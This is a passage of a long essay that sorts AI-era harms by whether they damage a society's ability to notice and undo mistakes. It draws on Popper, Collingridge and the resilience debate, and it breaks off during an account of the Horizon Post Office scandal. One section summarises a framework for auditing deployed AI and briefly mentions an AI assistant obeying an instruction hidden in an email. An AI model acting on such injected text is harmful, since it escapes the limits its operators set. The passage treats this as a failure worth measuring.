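# Sorting harms by whether a society can still notice and undo its mistakes

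## Two kinds of harm, and why the difference matters for AI risk

People usually rank the dangers of artificial intelligence by size and likelihood, but one can also sort them by how they affect a society's ability to find and reverse its own mistakes. Some disasters destroy lives and wealth but leave courts, newspapers, elections and laboratories working much as before. Other harms damage these institutions, and a society that loses them may be unable to restore them. The difference bears on a current dispute over whether governments should mainly prepare society to absorb harm from AI or mainly restrict who gets the technology.

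Two invented cases, set in the same country, cause the same number of deaths. In the first, criminals use an AI system to find a flaw in hospital software and shut a region's hospitals for a week. Surgeons postpone operations, ambulances drive further, and thirty patients die who would otherwise have lived. In the second, the legislature passes a law that lets ministers close any newspaper and dismiss any inspector for reporting an official failure. The ministry buys software that scans everything in print for offenders. Within weeks, an inspector who has discovered a contaminated medicine decides to keep quiet, and thirty patients die from taking it.

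Real events come close to the first case. On 26 October 2026, a cyberattack on the University of New Mexico's health system led it to cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics and divert ambulances, leaving the state without its only top-level trauma centre, according to NDTV's *US Hospital Network Closes Clinics, Diverts Ambulances After Cyberattack*. The hospitals reopened that night and the clinics the next day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Incident Forces UNM Health to Cancel Surgeries, Divert Ambulance*. Such attacks are common. The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026) cites a US count of more than 65 that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026.

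The New Mexico health system told the public about the attack the same day. Two rival hospital groups took in patients, the FBI came to help, and a professor of cybersecurity policy told reporters that defences were still poor. In Cleveland, another hospital group took its systems offline on 22 October, and its online services were still patchy more than two weeks later. A lifelong patient complained about this on local television and asked for "a little bit more honesty" in the updates (News 5 Cleveland, *UH patients face longer phone waits as cyber incident disruption continues*). Under the law in the second case, a station with a similar complaint about a state hospital would have to decide whether airing it was worth the risk of closure.

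### The terms

A society's *correction capacity* is its ability to notice a mistake, trace its cause, decide to change course and carry out the change. Its *correcting institutions* are the bodies and practices that do this, such as elections, courts, the press, regulators, auditors and science. The hospital attack is a *value-destroying harm* because it kills people and loses money but leaves correction capacity about as it was. The censorship law is a *capacity-reducing harm*, meaning one that lowers correction capacity, whatever else it destroys. The difference is one of degree. Even the hospital attack lowers correction capacity slightly, because a week without hospital records leaves a gap in the data that epidemiologists use.

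Some capacity-reducing harms are worse than others because they disable the institutions that would have to reverse them, so they last or grow without further action. These are *self-entrenching harms*. The censorship law is a good candidate if ministers can also use it against anyone who campaigns for its repeal. It is a weaker candidate if judges can still strike it down, or if the country keeps *removability*, the ability of the governed to dismiss a government without bloodshed, which the philosopher Karl Popper considered the mark of democracy. The *recovery threshold* is the level of correction capacity below which correcting institutions can no longer repair themselves. It has no agreed value and presumably differs from country to country.

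A *recoverable harm* is one after which people can still find and undo the mistake behind it, though its victims may never recover. A cyberattack that kills thirty hospital patients counts as recoverable because society can still patch the software and prosecute the attackers.

The last kind, a *shielded harm*, goes uncorrected because of a weakness that already existed. The law scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, describe a person whose lungs are damaged by breathing in carbon nanotubes, an industrial nanomaterial. The victim cannot tell which of many manufacturers is responsible. Courts want studies of human populations, and none exist yet. The damage may take decades to appear, by which time the company may have closed. The harm would probably go without a remedy, but only because courts were already bad at handling slow injuries from unfamiliar substances. An uncorrected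 harm is therefore weak evidence that the harm damaged society's ability to correct its mistakes.

### Resilience, nonproliferation and the argument from slow diffusion

*Resilience*, as a policy, means preparing a society to limit, absorb and recover from harm wherever it arises. *Nonproliferation* means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI capabilities. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience and against nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies while people and organisations kept control of them.

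The argument depends a good deal on how quickly AI's effects arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. Methods may advance quickly, but diffusion has historically taken decades. Electric dynamos barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used it but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. If effects arrive this gradually, institutions have time to anticipate problems and adapt.

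The usage figures are old for this field, but the premise doesn't depend on capabilities standing still. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate their position and expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing fast. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) challenges the premise more directly, arguing that adoption of AI in American critical infrastructure is outpacing the ability to safeguard against the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor expected diffusion to stay slowest in high-stakes work, so this challenges the premise where it should be strong. Attackers are a separate matter because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they have no organisation to rebuild before they can do damage.

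The 2025 essay takes its definition of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who define it at its simplest as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They compare it with three other ways of governing a new technology. Regulators who use risk analysis estimate dangers in advance and reduce them to an acceptable level, while those who use precaution hold a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe. Liability makes whoever caused an injury pay for it afterwards. Resilience also takes effect after the event, but it is planned beforehand. Marchant and Stevens give the example of a storm that hits a local electricity network. If the network is resilient, few households lose power, and the company quickly reconnects those that do.

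In 2017 they already thought resilience was the best fit for AI, because they considered the danger from superintelligence "diffuse and distant". But they added in a parenthesis that the case for precaution is much stronger where the likely risks are serious and irreversible. Their example is research that makes a flu virus more contagious, where one escape could cause a catastrophe that can't be undone.

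Narayanan and Kapoor widen the definition a little. They want both to limit the damage when harm occurs and to make harm less likely when a shock occurs. A shock might be the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or a developer's decision to release them for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". They sort the measures into four groups.

1. Measures for the resilience of society in general. These protect the foundations of democracy, especially the ones that AI weakens, and the examples are a free press and equitable labour markets.
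2. Measures that make good defences and good policy possible: research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, international cooperation, public understanding of AI.
3. Measures that help whatever AI turns out to be. Early warning systems belong here, as do defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, mandatory reports of adverse events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
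4. Measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, such as competition through open model releases, wide access to AI for defenders, and several regulators in place of one.

The authors call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people with quite different views of AI can agree on them. They also cautiously recommend the fourth group, and want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than the authors expect.

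Nonproliferation includes export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight release. It aims to limit dangerous systems to a handful of actors so that governments can watch them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments could not enforce it. Many organisations already share their code, data and training methods. Training a leading model is expensive, but a state or a rich company can afford it, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost for everyone else. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule. Inspectors might watch the large data centres, but this becomes less effective as training gets cheaper, so a government determined to keep the restriction would need increasingly harsh measures.

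They also object that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. With few suppliers, many products depend on the same model, and an attacker who finds a flaw in that model can exploit it in all of them. They cite the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many machines shared the same weaknesses. A society that has relied on keeping the technology scarce also has few other defenses when the weights leak or a rival learns to train its own model. And if only a few companies can build the best systems, only their employees have the deep access that safety research needs.

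The argument about enforcement is strongest against restrictions meant to deny access permanently. It is weaker against those meant only to delay access, because a restriction that leaks after a year has still given defenders a year. The argument about single points of failure applies to delay as well, since concentrated supply creates shared weaknesses even if it lasts only a year.

### Who is left to respond

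Resilience mostly takes effect after harm has begun, so it depends on people who can still detect the harm and institutions that still have the power and will to act. New Mexico had these, but the thirty deaths from contaminated medicine occurred in a country that is losing them. More money for hospitals would not solve that problem.

Some of the tools in Marchant and Stevens would still work under the censorship law. A redundant system can take over when the main one fails, regardless of what newspapers are allowed to print. But most of their tools depend on institutions. Monitoring a product after its release requires staff who can report bad news without losing their jobs. A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a fixed date, only helps if legislators are free to let the law expire. Marchant and Stevens also adopt a fuller definition of resilience from ecology, in which a resilient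 system keeps its function, structure and feedbacks through shocks. The censorship law damages those feedbacks. Because it removes some of a society's resilience, one can hardly treat it as just another shock for resilience to absorb.

Slow diffusion is also less reassuring in such a case. Extra time helps if somebody is watching for harm, but a press that loses a few newsrooms every year publishes fewer and fewer warnings about its own decline.

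Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate these points. Protecting the foundations of democracy comes first among their four groups of resilience policies, and whistleblower protection and adverse event reports also help a society correct its mistakes. They list the decline of the free press, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance among the systemic risks of AI. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than the catastrophic ones, although they doubt that systemic risks threaten human existence. In their 2025 *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they admit that they should have been clearer about the role of resilience against diffuse risks. Narayanan goes further in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, where he calls protecting the foundations of democracy "the best defense against catastrophic risks".

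The open question is which measures to fund first, and when. The four groups come without a ranking or a schedule, and governments can rarely afford all of them, so somebody has to decide whether the next grant goes to hospital backups or to the independence of inspectors. If the other measures depend on working institutions, there is a case for funding the first group first, and early, because later there may be nobody in a position to carry it out. There is also a decent case against this, since "the foundations of democracy" is broad enough to justify almost any spending, and patients die of neglected hospital software in the meantime. A harder question is whether the exception for irreversible risks covers self-entrenching harms. Marchant and Stevens had an escaped virus in mind, but a self-entrenching harm may be just as hard to reverse, for political rather than biological reasons.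 If the exception covers it, their own reasoning favours prevention for this class of harm, and a strategy built mainly on recovery needs to be amended.

To classify a particular harm, an analyst first traces how a mistake comes to light and who then undoes it. The analyst can then classify the harm by what it does to that process, and estimate the consequences of losing the correction. This estimate needs to be checked against history, because almost any damage to an institution can look permanent in theory, and countries have sometimes recovered from severe damage. The analyst chooses a response only after these steps.

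## Popper's test: can bad rulers be removed without bloodshed?

The idea of judging harms by how they affect a society's ability to correct its mistakes goes back to the theory of democracy of Karl Popper (1902–1994), who was mainly a philosopher of science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he developed the theory in New Zealand around the time of the Second World War, after seeing democracy collapse in his native Austria and across Europe, and called the two resulting works his "war effort". In the longer one, *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argues that political philosophers since Plato have asked the wrong question.

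The usual answers to the question "Who should rule?" all name someone who sounds good: the wisest, the people, the industrial workers, the master race. Popper thinks such answers are useless. Even those who give them admit that actual rulers often fall short, and he suspected that rulers had rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, so he thinks it makes more sense to plan for bad ones. Asking who should rule also implies that whoever holds power can do more or less as they like, but even a tyrant depends on his secret police and his hangmen and has to play one group off against another.

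Supreme power also poses a logical problem, because whoever gets it may decide to hand it to someone else. The wisest man may conclude that the best man should rule, the best man may prefer majority rule, and the majority may want a tyrant. A democrat who believes that the majority is always entitled to its way must then both oppose the tyrant and obey him.

Popper therefore asks how to organise political institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. He starts by dividing governments into two types. The governed can dismiss the first without bloodshed, for example at a general election, but can remove the second only by a successful revolution, which in most cases means they can't remove it at all. He calls the first type democracy and the second tyranny, but doesn't insist on those labels. In *On the Theory of Democracy*, an essay for Der Spiegel (1987), he says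 more bluntly that there are only two forms of state. Britain and Denmark pass the test although they are monarchies, and the German Democratic Republic fails it despite calling itself democratic.

Popper's 1945 definition of democracy requires both institutions for dismissing rulers and traditions that stop the people in power from easily destroying those institutions. A country doesn't really qualify if voters could remove the government today but the government could cancel tomorrow's election without much trouble.

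Popper's question also narrowed over the years. In 1945 he asked how to limit the damage bad rulers can do, and he discussed checks and balances alongside elections. In *From the archives* (1988), an article for The Economist, he asked how to constitute a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. The earlier version is more useful for sorting harms, because a ruler who leaves office peacefully may have done great damage first.

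### Finding errors matters more than finding an authority

Popper held that all knowledge is conjectural. Scientists propose theories, test them and throw out the ones that fail. In a 1960 lecture, *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance*, he drew a parallel with politics. Philosophers had argued over whether reason or the senses were the best source of knowledge, much as they had argued over who should rule, and in both cases they were looking for an authority to trust. Popper replied that no source is free of error, so it is better to ask how we can detect and eliminate errors.

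Under Popper's test, a defender of democracy has to show that mistakes are easier to find and reverse in a democracy than under the alternative. This argument doesn't require the majority to be wise, and in the 1988 article Popper declines to say that it is even usually right.

Popper's best argument for this test concerns a benevolent dictator. Such a ruler sincerely wants to help, but he still needs information about whether his measures work. Authoritarian rule discourages criticism, so he won't easily hear the complaints that would provide it. The problem is worse for someone who sets out to rebuild a whole society. The upheaval inconveniences so many people that he must ignore many complaints as unreasonable, and he will inevitably suppress reasonable ones too.

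Popper's remedy is *piecemeal reform*, changing one institution at a time to deal with a known evil. His examples include health insurance, arbitration courts and changes to schooling. If a reform of this size goes wrong, the damage is limited, and people can see what caused it and adjust the reform. A government that remakes taxes, schools and land ownership in the same year will struggle to work out which change caused shortages. Once people have sacrificed enough for a sweeping plan and powerful interests depend on its success, its supporters also have too much at stake politically to admit that it has failed.

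Popper argued that small experiments can teach us about a whole society, an claim he expected critics to dispute. A new tax or a new kind of insurance, for example, is an experiment within ordinary life that doesn't require remodeling everything else. He agreed that a trial of socialism in an isolated village would be of little value. He also admitted that engineers plan entire factories on paper, but said they can do this only because of a long record of small improvements to earlier factories.

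Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, argues that the line between piecemeal and utopian reform is hard to maintain on Popper's own terms. Engineering can show which means serve a given end but not which end to choose, and Popper separates facts from decisions so strictly that he has no rational method left for choosing one. His use of the terms also suggests that the line is unclear. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his two wartime works.

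A more serious difficulty for sorting harms is that the size of a reform is a poor guide to whether anyone can undo it. The censorship law is a single statute, yet it may be self-entrenching. Britain's National Health Service took over most of the country's hospitals on one day in 1948, but later governments have reorganised it repeatedly. Keeping reforms small therefore isn't enough without a rule about which reforms to refuse at any size.

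### The one change a constitution should forbid

Popper gives such a rule in chapter 19 of *The Open Society*, where he criticises Marxists for keeping open the option of violent revolution. He lists seven principles that the main parties must accept for democracy to work, and Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010) reproduces them. Under the third, a consistent democratic constitution should exclude only legal changes that would "endanger its democratic character".

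Because of the word "only," a legislature under this rule may pass a ruinous budget or a foolish tariff, which opponents have to fight by ordinary political means, but it may not abolish those means. Later in the list, Popper argues that if democracy is destroyed, all rights go with it, and any economic benefits people still enjoy will last only as long as the rulers choose. He also wants preserving democracy to be the first consideration in every fight over reform.

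Popper's test already ranks harms to a society's ability to correct its mistakes above other harms. A bad budget and the abolition of elections might make a country equally poor, but after a bad budget voters can still elect someone to repair the damage.

Popper ranks kinds of legal change but doesn't say how much of one kind would outweigh another. Closing the polling stations an hour early makes a government slightly harder to remove, but it would be absurd to call that worse than a famine. His reason for the ranking is that every other right depends on democracy. That reason applies fully to a change that would end democracy, but only weakly to minor damage that the next parliament can repair. So the rule supports a strong presumption against self-entrenching harms and a much weaker one against capacity-reducing harms as a whole.

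Popper gives an example of majority tyranny in which everybody under six feet votes to make everybody over six feet pay all the taxes. Yet the third principle doesn't clearly forbid this tax, provided that tall people keep the vote and may campaign for repeal. As a permanent minority, they could campaign forever and lose every time. In the terms used here, the tax is a shielded harm, since it survives because of a weakness that majority rule had all along.

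### Can a majority vote to end removability?

Plato saw that a free people might call for a tyrant, and Popper says this has happened a number of times. Popper can oppose such a tyrant without contradicting himself because he does not base democracy on the majority's right to rule. In his view, a democrat accepts majority decisions to keep democratic institutions working, but is free to campaign against any decision. If a majority destroys those institutions, the democrat learns that no method of avoiding tyranny is foolproof, but still has no reason to stop resisting tyranny.

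In 1988 Popper went further: "No majority, however large, ought to be qualified to abandon this rule of law." He said that most constitutions require something like a two-thirds or three-quarters vote for such a change, a requirement that makes the change harder but still allows it.

Many constitutions now contain the sort of lock he wanted. *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* cites a count by the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai, who found provisions that no amendment may change in 76 of the 143 constitutions enacted between 1989 and 2013 (53%), a larger share than in earlier periods. The article also reports that the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned drafters to reserve these provisions for the basic principles of the democratic order.

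The warning is a good one, because an unamendable clause itself prevents correction. Until 1808, the US Constitution barred any amendment to the clause that protected the import of slaves. *Democratic revisability and the legitimacy of constitutional entrenchments* describes critics who object to entrenchment in general. They think only British-style parliamentary sovereignty does justice to democracy, because people disagree deeply about values and majorities should decide the law.

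Popper can partly answer these critics, since he would lock in only the means of changing everything else. But somebody has to judge whether a proposed change "endangers" democracy. The seven principles don't specify who, and that person can be mistaken or dishonest. A court could strike down a harmless electoral reform on these grounds. A government could ban its main rival, or claim emergency powers and postpone an election, and say it was protecting democracy.

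### Deutsch's generalisation

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch extends Popper's test to cover policies as well as rulers. He argues that good institutions make it as easy as possible to remove a bad ruler or policy without violence, and also to detect that either is a mistake. He turns this idea into a moral rule against destroying the means of correcting mistakes.

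The case for the rule is that people will always make mistakes, including moral ones, so any value they try to make permanent could be mistaken. Whichever of their beliefs prove false, they will need a way to find out and change course, and that ability is the last thing they should give up.

In an imagined dialogue, Deutsch has Socrates wonder whether the only moral imperative is not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes, and whether all other moral truths follow from it. That seems too strong. Torturing a prisoner in secret is wrong, and we shouldn't have to trace its effects on error correction to know this. But Deutsch raises the idea as a question, and sorting harms requires only the weaker claim that losing the ability to correct mistakes is a further harm, on top of lost lives and money.

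### Do voters punish the right mistakes?

Dismissing a government corrects an error only if voters have some idea of who made it. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that they do. Their most famous evidence is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916, a few months before President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election. They compared Wilson's vote in the state's beach counties with the vote they would expect from his 1912 result and the rest of the state. They estimated that the attacks, which he could not have prevented, had reduced his vote there by about three percentage points. They concluded, in a 2002 paper and again in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), that suffering voters tend to punish whoever is in office, whether or not the government could have helped.

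In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the claim that shark attacks hurt the president's party. They gathered every recorded fatal shark attack in US history and county presidential election results from 1872 to 2012, and found little evidence for it. The New Jersey effect shrank when they made other reasonable statistical choices, and a related result for individual beach towns shrank when they corrected for changes in town boundaries. They also applied the original method to states and elections without any shark attacks, and it produced apparent effects often enough that the 1916 result could easily be due to chance. Achen and Bartels published a reply defending their reading.

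Fowler and Hall seem to have the stronger argument, and the shark attacks are now weak evidence about how people vote. The worry about voters is harder to dismiss, because Achen and Bartels also cite droughts, floods, and signs that voters judge a president's economic record mostly by its last few months.

Popper's minimal claim, that democracies can remove bad rulers without bloodshed, would hold even if voters judged governments as blindly as Achen and Bartels say. He admitted that voters often misjudge. A country that dismisses its governments for poor reasons still does so without killing anybody, and it gives few rulers time to entrench themselves.

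Two of Popper's stronger claims would be less convincing. In the Der Spiegel essay he says that a government facing dismissal has a strong incentive to keep people content, but that incentive does less to improve policy if bad luck loses as many votes as bad decisions. His comparison with science would also be weaker, because scientists can drop a theory when it fails a particular test, while voters judge years of decisions, the state of the economy and the character of the candidates all at once. By Popper's own standard for reform, an election is a badly designed experiment, since so many things change at once that nobody can tell which one produced the result.

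### Voters can't act on what they never hear

Even voters with perfect judgment need evidence to judge their rulers. Under the censorship law, votes might still be counted fairly, but ministers would lose none over the contaminated medicine because no voter would have heard of it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson addresses this problem in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006) by comparing three explanations of how democracies might find good answers. The oldest is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has a better than even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

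Real voters aren't independent, though. They read the same newspapers and talk to each other. Under the theorem, this is a defect, but a democracy can hardly work without it. The theorem also leaves no room for dissent after the count, because if the majority is almost certainly right, those who lost should conclude that they were wrong.

Anderson also considers a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that under certain conditions a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. The theorem helps explain why it matters who takes part, but it does little to explain how the group later finds out that its solution has failed.

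Anderson prefers the view of the American philosopher John Dewey, who regarded policies as experiments and their consequences as the results. A society then needs people who can report what a policy has done to them, and officials who have to respond. Elections help, but they are too infrequent to be enough. She adds a free press, petitions, protests and public comment on proposed regulations. Dissent stays useful after a vote because the losing side keeps looking for signs that the decision was wrong.

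One of her examples comes from the economist Bina Agarwal's research on village groups that managed forests in India and Nepal. Men dominated the groups, but women gathered most of the firewood and fodder. The groups made worse rules because they left out the people who knew most about how villagers used the forest. Letting villagers vote out the leaders wouldn't have solved this by itself if the women still had no say in the discussion.

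Popper knew that elections weren't enough. He complained that officials are hard to hold accountable, and he hoped that universities and the press would spread the habit of critical discussion. But he sorted governments only by whether they can be removed without bloodshed, which is the last stage of correcting a mistake. Somebody has to uncover the failure before the vote, and courts may have to enforce the result against a government that refuses to go.

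### When removability and representation conflict

Popper applied his test to electoral systems and opposed proportional representation, under which parties win seats in proportion to their votes. More parties win seats this way, so coalition governments become the norm. Each partner can then blame the others for what the government did. Voters who expect a coalition hardly see themselves as voting anyone out, and they treat a loss of 5% or 10% as a temporary dip in popularity. A leader who loses an outright majority may stay in office by finding a small partner. Popper wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment", and thought two large parties made this most likely. A clear defeat also forces the losing party to examine its own mistakes.

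The systems Popper admired can keep a government in office against the wishes of most voters, which weakens his case that they make rulers removable. In 2005, Britain's Labour Party won a majority of seats with about 35% of the vote. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Popper overlooked divided government in the United States, where one party seldom controls the presidency and both houses of Congress, so voters there also struggle to assign blame.

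A two-party system can also make a government's mistakes harder to notice. A small party may be the only one in parliament that speaks for the people a policy has hurt. If the electoral system keeps that party out, voters may get a clearer choice of government but worse information about what the government has done. Popper denied that his preference for two parties made a country less open, and pointed out that Britain and the United States were very receptive to new ideas. That is fair, but it relies on newspapers and social movements to carry the complaints that small parties would otherwise bring into parliament. The two-party system is therefore riskier where the press is weak.

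### From rulers to harms

Most harms don't come from a ruler whom voters could dismiss. A flaw in hospital software, for example, comes from a company, possibly a foreign one. Applying Popper's test to such a harm means asking who can reverse the mistaken decision that allowed it, rather than whether a bad ruler can be removed. That may be a regulator, a court or the company's own engineers.

A yes-or-no answer is also inadequate, because a society can lose some of its ability to correct mistakes without losing all of it. And removing the people who made a mistake doesn't always undo it. Voters can dismiss a minister who approved a dangerous virus experiment, but that won't contain a virus that has already escaped. This is why David Collingridge, who applied Popper's approach to technology, asked how easily people could discover that a decision was wrong and how hard it would be to change.

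Popper attached a condition to his 1945 definition about whether those in power could easily destroy the means of removing them. We can apply almost the same condition to a harm by asking whether it gives anyone both a reason to block its correction and the power to do so. The criminals who shut down the hospitals want to avoid arrest, but the attack gives them no power over the police or the courts. The ministers behind the censorship law have both the reason and the power.

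## First step: trace how a mistake gets noticed and undone

Correcting a mistake usually takes several people, each with a different job. Suppose a factory ships a contaminated batch of medicine in a country with a free press and independent inspectors. A hospital pharmacist notices that several patients on the same drug have collapsed. A laboratory finds the contaminant and matches it to one batch. The hospital publishes the result, and the manufacturer gets a chance to dispute it. The medicines regulator then orders a recall, and inspectors visit pharmacies that are reluctant to give up their remaining stock.

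Patients may keep taking the medicine if any of these people fails. Their work falls into five stages:

1. Someone notices the harm. This is usually a victim or a worker close to the damage, such as a nurse, a clerk or a junior engineer. They need somewhere to report it and some confidence that reporting won't cost them their job. Failure here is hard to see, because a ward that records no errors may have excellent nurses or frightened ones. A good warning sign is a group of people with the same complaint who each believe they are the only one.
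2. Someone traces the cause. Auditors, scientists and investigators do this, and they need the raw records, the skill to read them and the freedom to reach an unwelcome answer. When this stage fails, investigators keep blaming whoever stood nearest the damage, or the only organisation with the records is the one under suspicion.
3. The finding becomes public and people can contest it. Journalists, lawyers and rival experts do most of this work. They need laws that don't punish accurate reports, and critics need enough money to hire a lawyer. Contesting also protects the accused, since the first explanation is often wrong. Signs of failure include secret settlements and experts who all work for one side.
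4. A body with authority decides to act. It may be a court, a regulator, a minister or a company board, and it needs legal power over the problem and no strong interest in leaving it alone. In a typical failure, each body explains that the matter belongs to another.
5. Someone carries out the decision against those who resist. This takes police, inspectors, engineers and officials who pay compensation, and it takes budgets. Powerful people must also be in the habit of obeying courts. Here failure is easy to spot, because there is an order and nothing changes.

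The stages overlap in practice. For example, a sensible regulator may suspend sales before anyone has found the contaminant. But strength at one stage rarely makes up for weakness at another. Under the censorship law described at the start, an inspector had already noticed the bad medicine, but even superb laboratories and honest judges would have had nothing to work on.

A sixth question is whether the institutions can repair their own faults. After a recall, a parliamentary committee may ask why inspectors missed the batch, and then change the inspection rules. This works if somebody outside the failed institution has the information and the power to reform it. If every reform needs the consent of the people who failed, the society may be near its recovery threshold, at least for that kind of mistake.

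### Collingridge: make mistakes cheap to find and cheap to fix

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy scholar David Collingridge applied Popper's approach to decisions under ignorance, where nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone say how likely each one is. He distrusted the usual advice, which is to estimate the probabilities anyway and choose the option with the best expected result. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he rejected the idea that a decision is rational only if it can be fully justified in advance. He wanted decision-makers to prefer options whose errors they would discover soon and still be able to correct.

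His best-known idea is the *dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". A town in 1905 could have laid out its streets in any way it liked, but few people there knew what a traffic jam was. Sixty years later everyone knew, but by then homes, shops and jobs depended on the car.

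Collingridge offered several measures of how correctable a decision is. *Control cost* is the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong, and *response time* is how long the remedy takes. A decision is *insensitive to error* if people can find and fix a mistake quickly and end up little worse off than if they had chosen correctly. A decision is *flexible* if it leaves other options open. When nobody can estimate the control cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because there is less to write off.

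Equally careless mistakes can do very different amounts of damage, depending on how long they take to find and fix. A billing error that costs customers £10,000 a month does £30,000 of damage if the company takes a month to find it and two more to fix it. If the company takes ten years to find and fix it, the same error costs customers £1.2 million.

Collingridge listed warning signs that a decision will be hard to reverse: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. A planner who has overestimated the demand for electricity can cancel the last few of twenty small power stations, but a half-built reactor is of little use.

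Some decisions also hide the evidence against them. Collingridge called one example the *hedging circle*. Planners forecast high growth in energy demand and build large power stations to be safe. Consumers use more energy because the supply is plentiful, so the forecast appears to have been right, and nobody finds out whether insulation would have been cheaper.

Collingridge was suspicious of experts too, especially where one dominates a field. His example was the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings produced a mistaken limit for safe exposure. His answer was to expect experts to disagree and let them argue openly for different policies.

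Collingridge concluded that societies should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps. This advice is hard to follow on climate change, which seems to require large, urgent changes, and Genus and Stirling concede that the tension remains. They also complain that he never explains how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how people with little power could influence decisions about it.

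The second gap matters more here because a mistake can be easy to fix and still last for decades if the people it harms are not the people who decide. An analyst therefore needs to use the five stages alongside Collingridge's measures, because the stages require asking who would act.

### Deployed AI and the people who should catch its errors

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) apply a similar idea to AI in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They argue that the most important failures of deployed AI are often quiet. These failures look like ordinary work and are spread across software, staff and management. They also "degrade correction", meaning they weaken the people and institutions that would have caught them.

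They sort what needs protecting into five layers of integrity. *Epistemic integrity* means that a system represents its evidence and uncertainty honestly enough for users to know when to trust it. *Control integrity* means that limits on what the system may do still work when the system is attacked. It fails, for instance, when an AI assistant follows an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email. *Temporal integrity* means that a system stays safe over long conversations and after updates, and that a false entry in its memory doesn't cause errors months later. *Organisational integrity* means that an organisation's staff can still audit the system, overrule it and say who is responsible. *Ecosystem integrity* concerns the wider supply of information, which AI-generated text may make more uniform and harder to check.

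Organisational integrity is the layer closest to the stages of correction. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to draft decisions and asks a clerk to approve 300 a day. The clerk has about a minute and a half for each case and no access to the claimant's file. Kasneci and Kasneci call this "fictional human oversight". They suggest testing for it by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find. They also propose measuring how long an organisation takes to detect and recover from a failure, and how many seriously wrong outputs somebody corrects before anyone acts on them.

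Kasneci and Kasneci describe their article as a perspective piece, and it contains no new data or estimates of how common these failures are. They cite experiments in which people accept wrong advice from AI, so the epistemic layer is fairly well supported. They are more tentative about the information ecosystem, where they describe emerging risk indicators. The framework is therefore useful as a list of things to measure, but it doesn't show whether AI has already made institutions worse at correcting themselves.

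It also deals mainly with organisations that would fix an error if they noticed it, but some would rather not know. The best-documented recent case of this involves ordinary accounting software, not AI, and the process of noticing and undoing the error failed at every stage.

### Horizon: twenty years to prove a software fault

Subpostmasters, usually called postmasters, run most British post offices under contract to the state-owned Post Office. In about September 1999 the Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon, made by a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Fujitsu, and by early 2002 every branch had it. Bugs in the software sometimes made a branch appear to have lost money that had never existed. The Post Office demanded that postmasters make up these shortfalls, and between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

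Around 1,000 people across the United Kingdom were wrongly prosecuted, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*. Thousands more had to repay imaginary losses. Some went to prison or became bankrupt. The public inquiry's first volume records that 59 victims contemplated suicide and 10 attempted it, according to Fenland Citizen's *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*.

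People noticed the problem almost at once. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025), by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, concludes that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce false losses. Postmasters began complaining as soon as they had the system, but many later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having trouble. This made each complaint look like one person's incompetence or dishonesty.

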